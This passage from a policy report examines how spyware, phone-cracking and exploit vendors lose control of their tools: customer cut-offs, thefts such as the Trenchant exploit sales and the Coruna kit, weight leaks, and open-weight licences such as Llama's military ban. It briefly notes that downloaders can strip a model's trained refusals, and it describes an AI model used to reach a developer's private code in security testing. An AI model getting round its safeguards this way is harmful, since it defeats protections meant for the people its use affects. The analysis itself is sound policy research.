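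Paragon and the Italian government disagreed about why their relationship ended. Paragon said it had offered to help find out whether its system had targeted Francesco Cancellato, the editor of an Italian news site, and had left when the government declined. Italian officials said that accepting would have exposed secret operations to a foreign company. If the logs are on the customer's premises and the customer refuses access, a vendor with a contractual right to investigate can leave but can't find out what happened.

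Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee, Copasir, queried the intelligence agencies' databases and logs. It found no sign that the agencies had targeted Cancellato, but found that they had targeted the activists Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio. It judged this lawful, which the activists dispute (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). In June 2025 the Citizen Lab confirmed Graphite infections on the iPhones of another journalist at Cancellato's news site and of a prominent European journalist whom it didn't name. Nobody has publicly established which customer was responsible.

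Surveillance can be lawful and still break a vendor's rules, as it would have here if the three men counted as activists under Paragon's terms. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was also about uses that the law allows but the vendor forbids. Paragon's departure seems to have ended the Italian agencies' use of Graphite, but it didn't change their legal power to monitor the men, and they could look for another supplier.

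ICE, the US immigration agency, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. The Biden administration suspended it within weeks to check whether it complied with an executive order on spyware, and the Trump administration lifted the suspension in August 2025. By then an American investment firm owned Paragon. In July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, demanded that ICE explain the purchase (CBS News, *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*). He also asked whether ICE had used the spyware inside the United States (Shaw, 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*).

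### What Intellexa's staff could see

Tal Dilian, a former commander of an Israeli military intelligence unit, founded the spyware group Intellexa. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Such a structure can make it hard to know which company sold the spyware and which country's export rules applied.

Intellexa's customers were supposed to run Predator themselves. In December 2025, Amnesty International and several news organisations published leaked material that included a recorded training session. In the recording, an instructor used TeamViewer, an ordinary program for controlling a computer remotely, to connect to a customer's system. The list of available connections included at least ten customers. When a colleague asked whether this was a test environment, the instructor said it was live. The screen showed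 attempts to infect real targets. Dilian denied through a lawyer that he had operated any cyber system.

The recording weakens the defence that a spyware vendor can't know what its customers do. It doesn't prove that NSO or Paragon had the same access, since each company builds its own system. It also doesn't show that Intellexa's staff looked for misuse. This kind of remote access is useful for repairs, and an engineer fixing a server may pay no attention to the names on the screen. But a vendor that could see its customers' targets and left journalists among them can't claim that the technology kept it from knowing.

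One of those targets was Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist whose phone was infected with Predator in 2021. The Citizen Lab confirmed the infection about eight months later, but Intellexa did not announce that it had cut off any customer. On 26 February 2026, a Greek court convicted Dilian and three others linked to the company of offences including illegal access to computer systems. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. The sentences are suspended until the appeal, and nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance.

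### Cellebrite's withdrawals

Cellebrite is much larger than the spyware vendors. It has 5,300 law enforcement clients in about 100 countries, according to Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026). Its main product, UFED, must be connected to a phone by cable. It bypasses the lock and copies the phone's data, in some cases within an hour.

In 2020 the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack and the newspaper Haaretz revealed that Russia's Investigative Committee, which prosecutes opposition figures, had used Cellebrite's tools more than 26,000 times. On 18 March 2021 Cellebrite announced that it was leaving Russia and halting government agencies' licences immediately. Three months later, Russian police used Cellebrite's UFED tool on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist they had just arrested.

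Pivovarov spent most of the next three years in prison. In autumn 2025, after his release, he asked the Citizen Lab to examine the phone. The Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* dates the extraction to about 17 June 2021. During his prosecution, the Russian authorities had given Pivovarov a report naming the Cellebrite products they used. They had searched his messages for the names of other opposition figures.

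Cellebrite states in its licence agreement that it can disable its products remotely. But the tools had an offline mode, and much of UFED, its phone-extraction system, kept working long after updates stopped. Cellebrite said that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that old equipment soon becomes ineffective.

There is something in the second point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 3% of phones a month become immune to an old unlocking tool because their owners update or replace them. After t months the tool would still open

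0.97ᵗ

of the phones it could open at first. That is 91% after three months, when the police unlocked Pivovarov's iPhone, and 48% after two years. A cut-off of this kind works eventually, but too late for anyone whom the police arrest in the first year or two.

A withdrawn tool will not become outdated if the customer can still get updates. Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026) cites official documents suggesting that Russia's Investigative Committee still used Cellebrite's UFED in 2022, and a Russian legal group's finding that officials may have obtained updates years after Cellebrite stopped selling there. In Hong Kong, where Cellebrite also ended sales, police reportedly kept buying its technology from resellers, who supplied updates too. Cellebrite is now moving its customers to subscriptions and says devices will stop working as soon as the licence expires.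 If this works as described, it would prevent former customers from continuing to use their devices offline, but a reseller could still buy a subscription for someone else.

### The suspension in Serbia

Amnesty International (2024) examined the phone of Slaviša Milanov, a Serbian journalist whom police had stopped that February. The police had unlocked it with Cellebrite's tool without asking for his passcode. While they held the phone, someone installed NoviSpy, Amnesty's name for a previously unknown spyware program that could switch on the camera and microphone. The installation depended on Cellebrite's tool to open the phone, although Cellebrite's products don't install spyware themselves.

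Cellebrite promised on 16 December 2024 to investigate. Nine days later, the authorities detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling party rally, and used the tool again on the student's phone, according to the SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group. On 25 February 2025 Cellebrite announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) welcomed the decision but called for independent oversight of such surveillance.

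Radio Free Europe later reported that the Serbian interior ministry's licence for several dozen Cellebrite tools was renewed in April 2025, two months after the suspension, and ran until mid-2026 (SHARE Foundation, *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*). Cellebrite had not named the customers it suspended, so it may have cut off some police units and kept others. If so, the restriction depended on the suspended units not borrowing equipment from others in the same ministry.

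Serbian activists still faced other tools in 2026. In September, the Citizen Lab confirmed in *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) that the iPhone of a member of the student protest movement had been infected with Pegasus.

Cellebrite has been inconsistent about when it cuts off customers. It ended contracts in Serbia, Russia, Belarus, Bangladesh, Hong Kong and China after reports of abuse or human rights concerns. It doesn't appear to have done so in Kenya or Jordan, although the Citizen Lab has forensic evidence of misuse in both.

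### Who finds the misuse

| Case | Who detected it | Time before detection | Did a cut-off end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, American diplomats, 2021 | Apple | Up to several months | Unknown, since NSO didn't name the customers |
| Paragon, Italy | WhatsApp, then the Citizen Lab | Unknown | Probably, for Graphite |
| Intellexa, Greece, 2021 | The Citizen Lab | About eight months | No known cut-off |
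| Cellebrite, Russia, 2021 | The Citizen Lab | About four years | No, the misuse came after the cut-off |
| Cellebrite, Serbia, 2024 | Amnesty International | About ten months | Doubtful, given the reported renewal |

Outsiders detected the misuse in all five cases. Some of the most important outsiders were technology companies protecting their own users, which had access to data that no university or charity has. WhatsApp could warn 90 people at once because the attacks passed through its service, whereas the Citizen Lab usually has to wait until someone brings in a phone.

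Public cases of spyware misuse are a biased sample. Researchers publish what they find, but a vendor that catches a customer has strong reasons to keep quiet, because secrecy clauses bind it and bad publicity hurts sales. Suppose vendors found 80 cases and disclosed 4, while outside researchers found 10 and published them all. Outside researchers would account for 10 of the 14 public cases, even though vendors had found eight times as many.

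Vendors have cut off some customers quietly. NSO's ten disconnections were mostly secret until the WhatsApp lawsuit, and Cellebrite (2024) says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. But Cellebrite bases these decisions partly on a country's political system and human rights record, so many may have had nothing to do with detected misuse. Ending sales also doesn't disable equipment that a customer already has, as the Russian case showed.

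One can test vendors' detection of misuse without counting secret cases by checking whether they had already cut off a customer when outsiders exposed it. Cellebrite's customer in Serbia and Paragon's in Italy still had access at that point, and the vendors acted only after publication. Any misuse they quietly stopped elsewhere doesn't excuse these failures. No one has shown that outsiders usually find misuse first, but they repeatedly find serious cases that vendors have missed or tolerated.

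Outsiders may find it harder to detect how customers use AI. Spyware and unlocking tools leave traces on the victim's phone that researchers can examine years later. If an intelligence service uses a language model to sort through intercepted messages, the model leaves no traces on the phones of the people who wrote them. The evidence exists only in the logs of the customer, the developer or a company between them.

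### The entity list and the American executive order

In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to send the company American technology. It added Intellexa in July 2023. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian and several Intellexa companies in 2024.

Being put on the US Commerce Department's Entity List hurts a company that wants to borrow money or attract respectable customers, and it can change a vendor's behaviour. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of internet-monitoring equipment, was added in February 2024 and removed that October, after agreeing to leave 56 countries. It had a great deal to gain from removal because it wanted to remain an ordinary supplier to telephone companies. Sanctions worked less well on Intellexa, which Google's security researchers found still active in December 2025. Late that month, the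 Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its own sanctions list, but not the company's founder, Tal Dilian.

NSO was still on the US entity list in June 2026. American investors had taken control of the company in October 2025, and it has lobbied to be removed. If the US government removed it simply because its owners were American, the listing would have changed who profits from Pegasus but done little for the people targeted with it.

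President Biden's executive order of March 2023 restricts government purchasing rather than banning spyware altogether. It forbids American agencies to use commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by foreign governments, and the government itself decides which products pose such risks. The order delayed ICE's contract with Paragon by almost a year but didn't prevent it. The suspension ended months after the Italian revelations, so ICE should at least be able to say how officials weighed them.

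### The Pall Mall Process and the courts

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and researchers together to address the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments, including Greece and Italy, endorsed its code of practice, which covers export controls, oversight of state agencies and help for victims. The code was still voluntary and had no penalties in September 2026, when Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, urged states to work towards binding, enforceable rules.

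A voluntary code can still be useful, because a parliament or journalist can hold a government to what it signed. But the governments that would have to enforce the rules are also the vendors' customers. The European Parliament ran into this problem after its committee of inquiry into spyware recommended a fund for victims' legal costs, an independent laboratory and notification of people the state had monitored. Three years later, neither the European Commission nor the member states had acted, committee member Saskia Bricmont told Rijtano. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) reported that someone had hacked a member of the committee with Pegasus during the inquiry.

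Courts have gone further, though slowly. The Greek convictions put individual executives at risk of prison, which a company can't treat as a business expense. In Spain and Hungary, by contrast, state secrecy has kept victims from learning even basic facts about their surveillance. Most lawsuits are also against the vendor, not the government that chose whom to spy on. In 2026, however, Britain's Supreme Court denied Bahrain immunity from a claim by exiled dissidents over spyware surveillance on British soil, according to *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Pundyk, 2026). The dissidents can now sue the customer itself, though they still have to prove their case.

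## Theft, leaks and the second-hand market

A spyware vendor can vet the governments it sells to, but it has no control over someone who steals its software or buys a stolen copy. After a theft, the vendor is left with measures that don't depend on a sales contract, such as getting the thief arrested or having a phone maker fix the flaw the software exploits.

### How a tool gets out

A tool can reach others through an insider, a break-in, capture during use, or a broker, and many cases involve more than one of these. Insiders copy what the seller already trusts them to handle, so defences against outsiders don't help much.

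In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of emails, customer records and source code stolen from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. Within days, criminals were exploiting a flaw in Adobe's Flash software that the files revealed. Hacking Team acknowledged that it could no longer control who used its technology. The company's business continued after the leak. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, reports that its successor, Memento Labs, has allegedly hacked media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia and Belarus.

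A tool can be captured during use because the attacker has to send it to the target, who may notice and keep it. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky spotted an attack on its own employees' iPhones while monitoring its office Wi-Fi. It named the campaign Operation Triangulation and told Apple about the flaws the attackers had used. A hostile target can reuse the code instead of reporting the flaws. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of tools belonging to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, a year before those tools became public. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an American attack.

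Brokers who buy and resell exploits let thieves reach buyers they could not find on their own. These sales may leave the buyers unaware of where the code came from and the thieves unaware of where it is going.

The NSA also lost a Windows exploit called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and nobody has publicly established how the group got it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) links the exploit to North Korea's WannaCry attack and the Russia-linked NotPetya attack. WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries that May, including some in British hospitals, and NotPetya followed in June, within eleven weeks of the exploit's publication.

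### The executive who sold Trenchant's exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools only for the United States and its allies. It kept its code on an air-gapped network, one with no internet connection. Peter Williams, a senior employee who had once worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, copied the code to a portable hard drive in Washington and Sydney. He then removed anything that could identify him or the company.

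Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the sales from court records. In April 2022 Williams contacted Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, under the name John Taylor. His first contract was worth about $240,000. By June 2025 he had sold eight components, each under a separate contract. The broker paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked and promised more if it kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month, because a software update can disable an exploit after the sale.

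Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker was selling one of its components. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In early 2025 Trenchant fired another researcher over a suspected leak. According to Uren, the researcher called himself "a scapegoat". Williams signed another $500,000 deal in June 2025, days before he met the FBI, and confessed when agents confronted him later that summer.

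On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had received at least that much, and his contracts promised more than $4 million. The department put Trenchant's loss at $35 million. Zero Day reports that a similar figure came from Williams's own estimate for at least two of the tools, and his lawyer complained that the defense had too little chance to question the company's claims. Trenchant and L3Harris are not accused of wrongdoing in the case, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

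Williams also lost control of the tools he sold. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he then sold at least one more tool. The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero on the day Williams was sentenced, and says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

The case led some activists to question whether private companies should make exploits at all. Uren disagrees. He argues that many agencies need these tools, that not all of them can develop their own, and that they have good reasons not to share. The NSA wants to keep an exploit secret for years, while the FBI may have to defend its methods in court after a single investigation. This is a fair defence of using contractors. Uren also expects governments to demand stricter checks on staff, but those checks would have had to catch a man with an intelligence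 career behind him. A rule against anyone copying code to a drive alone, or investigating a leak from their own department, would have addressed what Williams did.

### Coruna's three known users

An iPhone hacking kit called Coruna passed through even more hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows it through 2025.

| When Google saw it | Who was using it | Whom they targeted |
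|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A few selected people |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users visiting hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone who opened one of many fake financial websites |

Google had only parts of the kit until the criminals began using it widely. It then collected the whole kit from their fake websites and found 23 exploits, arranged into five complete ways of taking over a phone. Together, the exploits covered versions of Apple's iOS software released from September 2019 to December 2023. In one case the criminals had used a test version that left the internal names readable, and from these Google learned that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

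The kit first checked which phone and software a visitor had, then chose exploits to match. After breaking in, it installed a program to do what the operator wanted. The Chinese criminals' program searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". Nothing limited the exploits to the first customer's purposes, so a new owner could keep them, the expensive part of the kit, and replace the rest.

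In January 2024, Apple fixed the first flaw that Google identified, more than a year before Google saw anyone exploit it with Coruna. An old exploit is a poor tool for spying on one particular person, who may have updated their phone, but a thief can try it on a million phones and profit from the few whose owners haven't updated them. Exploits probably lose their value to spies well before they lose it to criminals, which would explain the second-hand market for them.

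Criminal use grew in 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that thieves used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices. She also cites a survey by iVerify, a phone security company, which attributed about 75% of the infections it found to criminals using Coruna or a similar kit called DarkSword. The survey is a rough guide to the whole population, because iVerify sells protection against such attacks and people who scan their phones may be more worried than most. Other companies have also found the kits in wide use. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that used exploits from the two families and had targets in over 47 countries.

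On 30 November, WhatsApp said it would require users on vulnerable versions of iOS to update and would log out those whose phones show signs of infection. WhatsApp didn't name the malware, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) infers that Coruna and DarkSword are the likely cause. Apple and WhatsApp can limit the damage without knowing who built the malware or who has it now.

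### The suggested link to an American contractor

Google says it is unclear how Coruna changed hands. Others have suggested that it began as an American government tool. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, told a webinar that this was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". The code contains long explanatory notes in fluent English, and iVerify saw similarities to earlier tools that it attributes to the United States.

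Kaspersky (2026) compared Coruna's code with the code it had captured from Operation Triangulation. It concluded that the same author had written the deepest-level exploits in both, and had kept developing them after Triangulation was exposed in 2023. Russian officials have blamed Triangulation on the NSA. Kaspersky's analysis is good evidence of a common author, but it doesn't identify the author's country or employer.

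Smalley goes further and reports that someone took Coruna from a defence contractor and that the theft is directly tied to Williams. The dates are consistent with this, since his sales ran from 2022 to mid-2025 and Coruna's code refers to Apple products from late 2023. However, the Justice Department has not said publicly which eight components he sold. Google first saw the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer had it, and that company might have bought it from the maker or from a broker. The link to Williams is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

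### Cobalt Strike and the recovery of some control

Sellers sometimes regain part of what they lost. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, and each licensed copy carries a customer number. Criminals have used pirated copies for years, especially in ransomware attacks, because the features that help testers imitate an intruder also work in real intrusions.

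In spring 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, to disrupt the servers behind pirated copies. British police led another operation in June 2024, which flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them within the week. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% over two years, and that the average time between finding a server and shutting it down was under one week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

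The 80% refers to copies that Fortra and its partners observed in the wild. This is a reasonable count, because intruders control Cobalt Strike from servers on the internet that researchers can scan for. But if a criminal hides a server better, it drops out of the count even though he is still using it. Some criminals also moved to rival programs, so the fall in pirated copies overstates the fall in attacks. Fortra also has an interest in reporting a large fall. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, still lists Cobalt Strike among the tools most often associated with what attackers do after a break-in.

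Despite these doubts, the campaign shows that enforcement can continue after a leak. It worked as well as it did because pirated copies depend on servers that other people can see and hosting companies can switch off, and because Fortra had partners with the money and legal standing to keep going for two years.

### Why the number of holders matters

A tool needs to leak only once. If n holders each have an independent probability p of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

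1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 30 holders has an independent 2% chance of leaking a capability in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With five holders it would be about 10%. Over five years, the chance with 30 holders rises to about 95%. The 2% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a seller with careful customers can still expect to lose control of the capability.

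Holders also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 29 of the 30 had a 1% chance and the last had a 31% chance, the average would still be 2% and the chance of at least one leak would be about 48%. Bringing the careless holder up to the standard of the others would cut this to 26%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk more by refusing one badly protected customer than by asking every customer for small improvements.

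As with handovers, failures may share a cause, such as a flaw in security software that several holders use. If all 30 always leaked together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak would be only 2%. Real holders fall somewhere between that and full independence. Holders are also easy to miscount. Trenchant was one company, but everyone who could copy its code to a drive was in effect a separate holder.

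### How model weights differ from exploits

Exploits are small enough to email, but the weights of a leading AI model are very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one gigabit a second, an intruder could copy it in a little over two hours. If the developer limited traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

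A limit on network traffic would not have stopped Williams, however. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, so developers also have to control who can enter the room, plug in a device or export a file. So does a customer that holds the weights on its own classified network. Disconnected networks like these are harder to attack from outside, but Williams stole from one at Trenchant.

Stolen model weights also keep working without the seller's help, so a thief could deliver them once and then cut off contact with the buyer. Exploits, by contrast, need upkeep, which is why Williams kept selling support and stayed in regular contact with his buyer for three years. That contact gave investigators more chances to find evidence.

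The largest difference is that Apple's updates can disable Coruna's exploits, but no update can disable a stolen model. A stolen model falls behind as better ones come out, but if it can find flaws in today's software, it will still be able to find them next year. By then, defenders with newer models may have repaired many of those flaws.

The methods used against Cobalt Strike would only partly help against stolen models. If thieves offered the public access to a stolen model, the developer could find the servers and ask the hosting company or a court to shut them down. If a foreign intelligence agency ran the model on its own machines, researchers would have nothing to scan for, though the agency would still need enough advanced chips.

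### Known leaks and breaches at AI developers

Weights have leaked from outsiders who received copies. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on an online forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. The watermark could help trace the copy's source but couldn't undo the leak. The recipients in both cases closely resemble the customers in the leak calculation, since the developers gave them access on the understanding that they wouldn't pass the models on.

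The known breaches at leading developers mostly involved things other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' discussions on an internal forum but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models, the New York Times reported a year later. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. In September 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code as part of security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code can help a rival build a model or an intruder plan another attack, but nobody can run OpenAI's models without the weights.

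On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviews used a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, to rate how well a developer protects its model weights against digital and physical theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report as placing both below level 3. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Rival governments are the most likely thieves of a model with special terms for one country's intelligence service, and current protection is weakest against them.

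No theft of a leading closed model's current weights is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who copies a model has good reason to hide the theft, and the developer still has its own copy. Trenchant had a secure network and a strong interest in protecting it, but it learned of the thefts only when its code turned up with a foreign broker, two and a half years after Williams's first sale.

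## Open release of models and code

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer has little more technical control over the model than if it had been stolen. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Downloaders can remove the model's trained refusals and share the altered version.

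Once a model is openly released, a customer-specific restriction exists mainly as a condition in the licence. A developer can also leave sensitive material out of the training data, as Khlaaf and colleagues recommend for personal data that could help a military choose targets. This is harder to undo than a model's refusals, because a downloader has to find the missing material and train the model on it. But it affects every user equally, so it can't reserve a capability for one customer.

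### What a downloader gets

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but publishers release different things.

| Release | What the publisher provides | What a downloader can do without the publisher | What the downloader still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | A readable program, under a licence that permits any use | Run, inspect, change and share the program | For AI training code, a trained model |
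| Open-weight model | The trained weights, usually with code to run them | Run, copy and fine-tune the model, and remove its refusals | The training data, and so a full account of what the model learned |
| Fully open model | Weights, training code and training data | All of the above, plus check the data and retrain the model with changes | Often the money to retrain it |

Most of the strongest downloadable models are open-weight only, including the Kimi models from Moonshot and the GLM models from Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the weights, data and training code for its OLMo models.

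A developer that releases a model's weights gives up nearly all control over how the model is used, but provides only part of what outsiders need to examine it. A police force that wants to analyse intercepted messages needs only the weights, while a researcher who wants to know why the model gives certain answers may also need the training data.

Someone who downloads a model for military work doesn't need one built for that purpose. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that general models cost little to move from one field to another, so the model behind a customer support service could also help with intelligence analysis.

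### Licences that forbid certain uses

A use-based licence lets people copy and change a model but forbids a list of uses. An international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The licence forbade, for example, fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A flow-down term required anyone who passed on BLOOM, or a model based on it, to impose the same limits, but the publisher may never learn that the later users exist.

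Such a licence isn't open source under the standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, adopted in 1998. The definition says a licence may not restrict use in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. This rule has a practical purpose, because a program may combine hundreds of components by different authors. If each author banned different uses, a company would have to check every list before using the program. Vague bans also cause trouble. The programmer Douglas Crockford released some software on condition that people use it "for Good, not Evil". Crockford said he eventually gave IBM special permission to use it for evil, and some organisations refused to distribute it.

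A publisher that discovers a breach can cancel the licence, sue, ask websites to remove copies, or refuse to supply the next version. In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a federal appeals court held that the author of free software can enforce licence conditions through copyright. But copyright may not apply to model weights, and a user who got the file from a friend may never have accepted the licence as a contract.

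The publisher also has to find the breach, and it has no logs of how the model is used. Licences therefore work best against users who are easy to see and have something to lose in court. Since Llama 2, Meta has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of a model's release to request a separate licence. A company that large would struggle to hide a product based on Llama, and Meta could sue it, whereas a foreign military laboratory could use the model in secret and would be beyond the reach of a lawsuit.

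### Llama's ban on military use

Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses (Mobile World Live). On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had used Llama to develop a military tool called ChatBIT (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Daily Maverick, 2024). The evidence was a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Chinese army's main research body (The Japan Times, 2024). The researchers wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions.

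The system used a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on one powerful graphics card. The Japan Times identifies the model as Llama 2, while The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* says only Llama-13B. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, but their paper doesn't say exactly what they meant to use it for.

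Chinese researchers claimed that ChatBIT, their military model based on Meta's Llama, had outperformed some models that were nearly 90% as capable as one of OpenAI's, according to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024). The claim compared ChatBIT with those models rather than directly with OpenAI's, and a model trained on military dialogues should do well on similar questions. ChatBIT's general ability was probably much lower. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 39.9 across four benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, according to SemiAnalysis.

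The reports show that Meta's licence didn't stop a military research team from building ChatBIT on Llama, but they don't show that any military unit used ChatBIT. Llama probably gave the team nothing it couldn't have found in China, because Alibaba and other Chinese companies had published stronger models by June 2024. According to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*, Meta called the use "unauthorized" and the Llama version "outdated". Both descriptions were fair, but Meta had no way to take the model back.

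Three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Meta was making Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors. Meta had probably made the decision before the news about China, since the defence contractor Scale AI, which counts Meta among its investors, was already fine-tuning Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses, according to Fortune (2024). *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Scale AI's version was called Defense Llama and was based on Llama 3.

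American defence contractors could already download Llama before Meta permitted them to use it, so the permission mattered only to organisations that cared about breaking Meta's terms. The earlier ban had probably restrained these contractors more than it restrained Chinese military researchers, because the contractors had lawyers to advise them and assets to lose in a lawsuit.

Meta kept the ban for everyone else. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that enforcing it "remains a challenge". In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to several allies in Europe and Asia, and to NATO and European Union institutions. Meta has become less open with its newest models. It released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group, lists the model as available only through hosted access. This gives Meta control over who uses Muse Spark, but people can keep using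 and sharing the Llama models they already have.

### Ghidra, a tool the NSA gave away

Governments sometimes publish capabilities they built for themselves. In March 2019 the NSA released Ghidra, a program that its analysts had used for years to study software when they didn't have its source code. Ghidra turns the machine instructions in a finished program into code close to what a programmer would write, so an analyst can work out what a suspected virus does. The NSA published Ghidra's source code a month later.

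The main commercial alternative to Ghidra, the NSA's software, cost thousands of dollars, more than many students and small organisations could afford. The release also helped the NSA, because new recruits could arrive knowing how to use Ghidra. Within hours of the release, an outside researcher noticed that one of Ghidra's debugging settings could let an intruder run code on the user's computer. Volunteers have since contributed fixes and new features.

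Criminals can use Ghidra too, for instance to look for flaws to exploit. But it contains no exploits, and criminals already had similar tools, so the release probably helped defenders more than it helped them. The NSA could also choose what to publish and when, which it couldn't do when it lost EternalBlue. It would have struggled to forbid particular uses of Ghidra, since American copyright doesn't cover work that federal employees write as part of their jobs.

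### How a closed capability becomes open

A developer may publish a model that it previously only hosted. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it already had a newer model to sell. The wait can be much shorter. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which it did.

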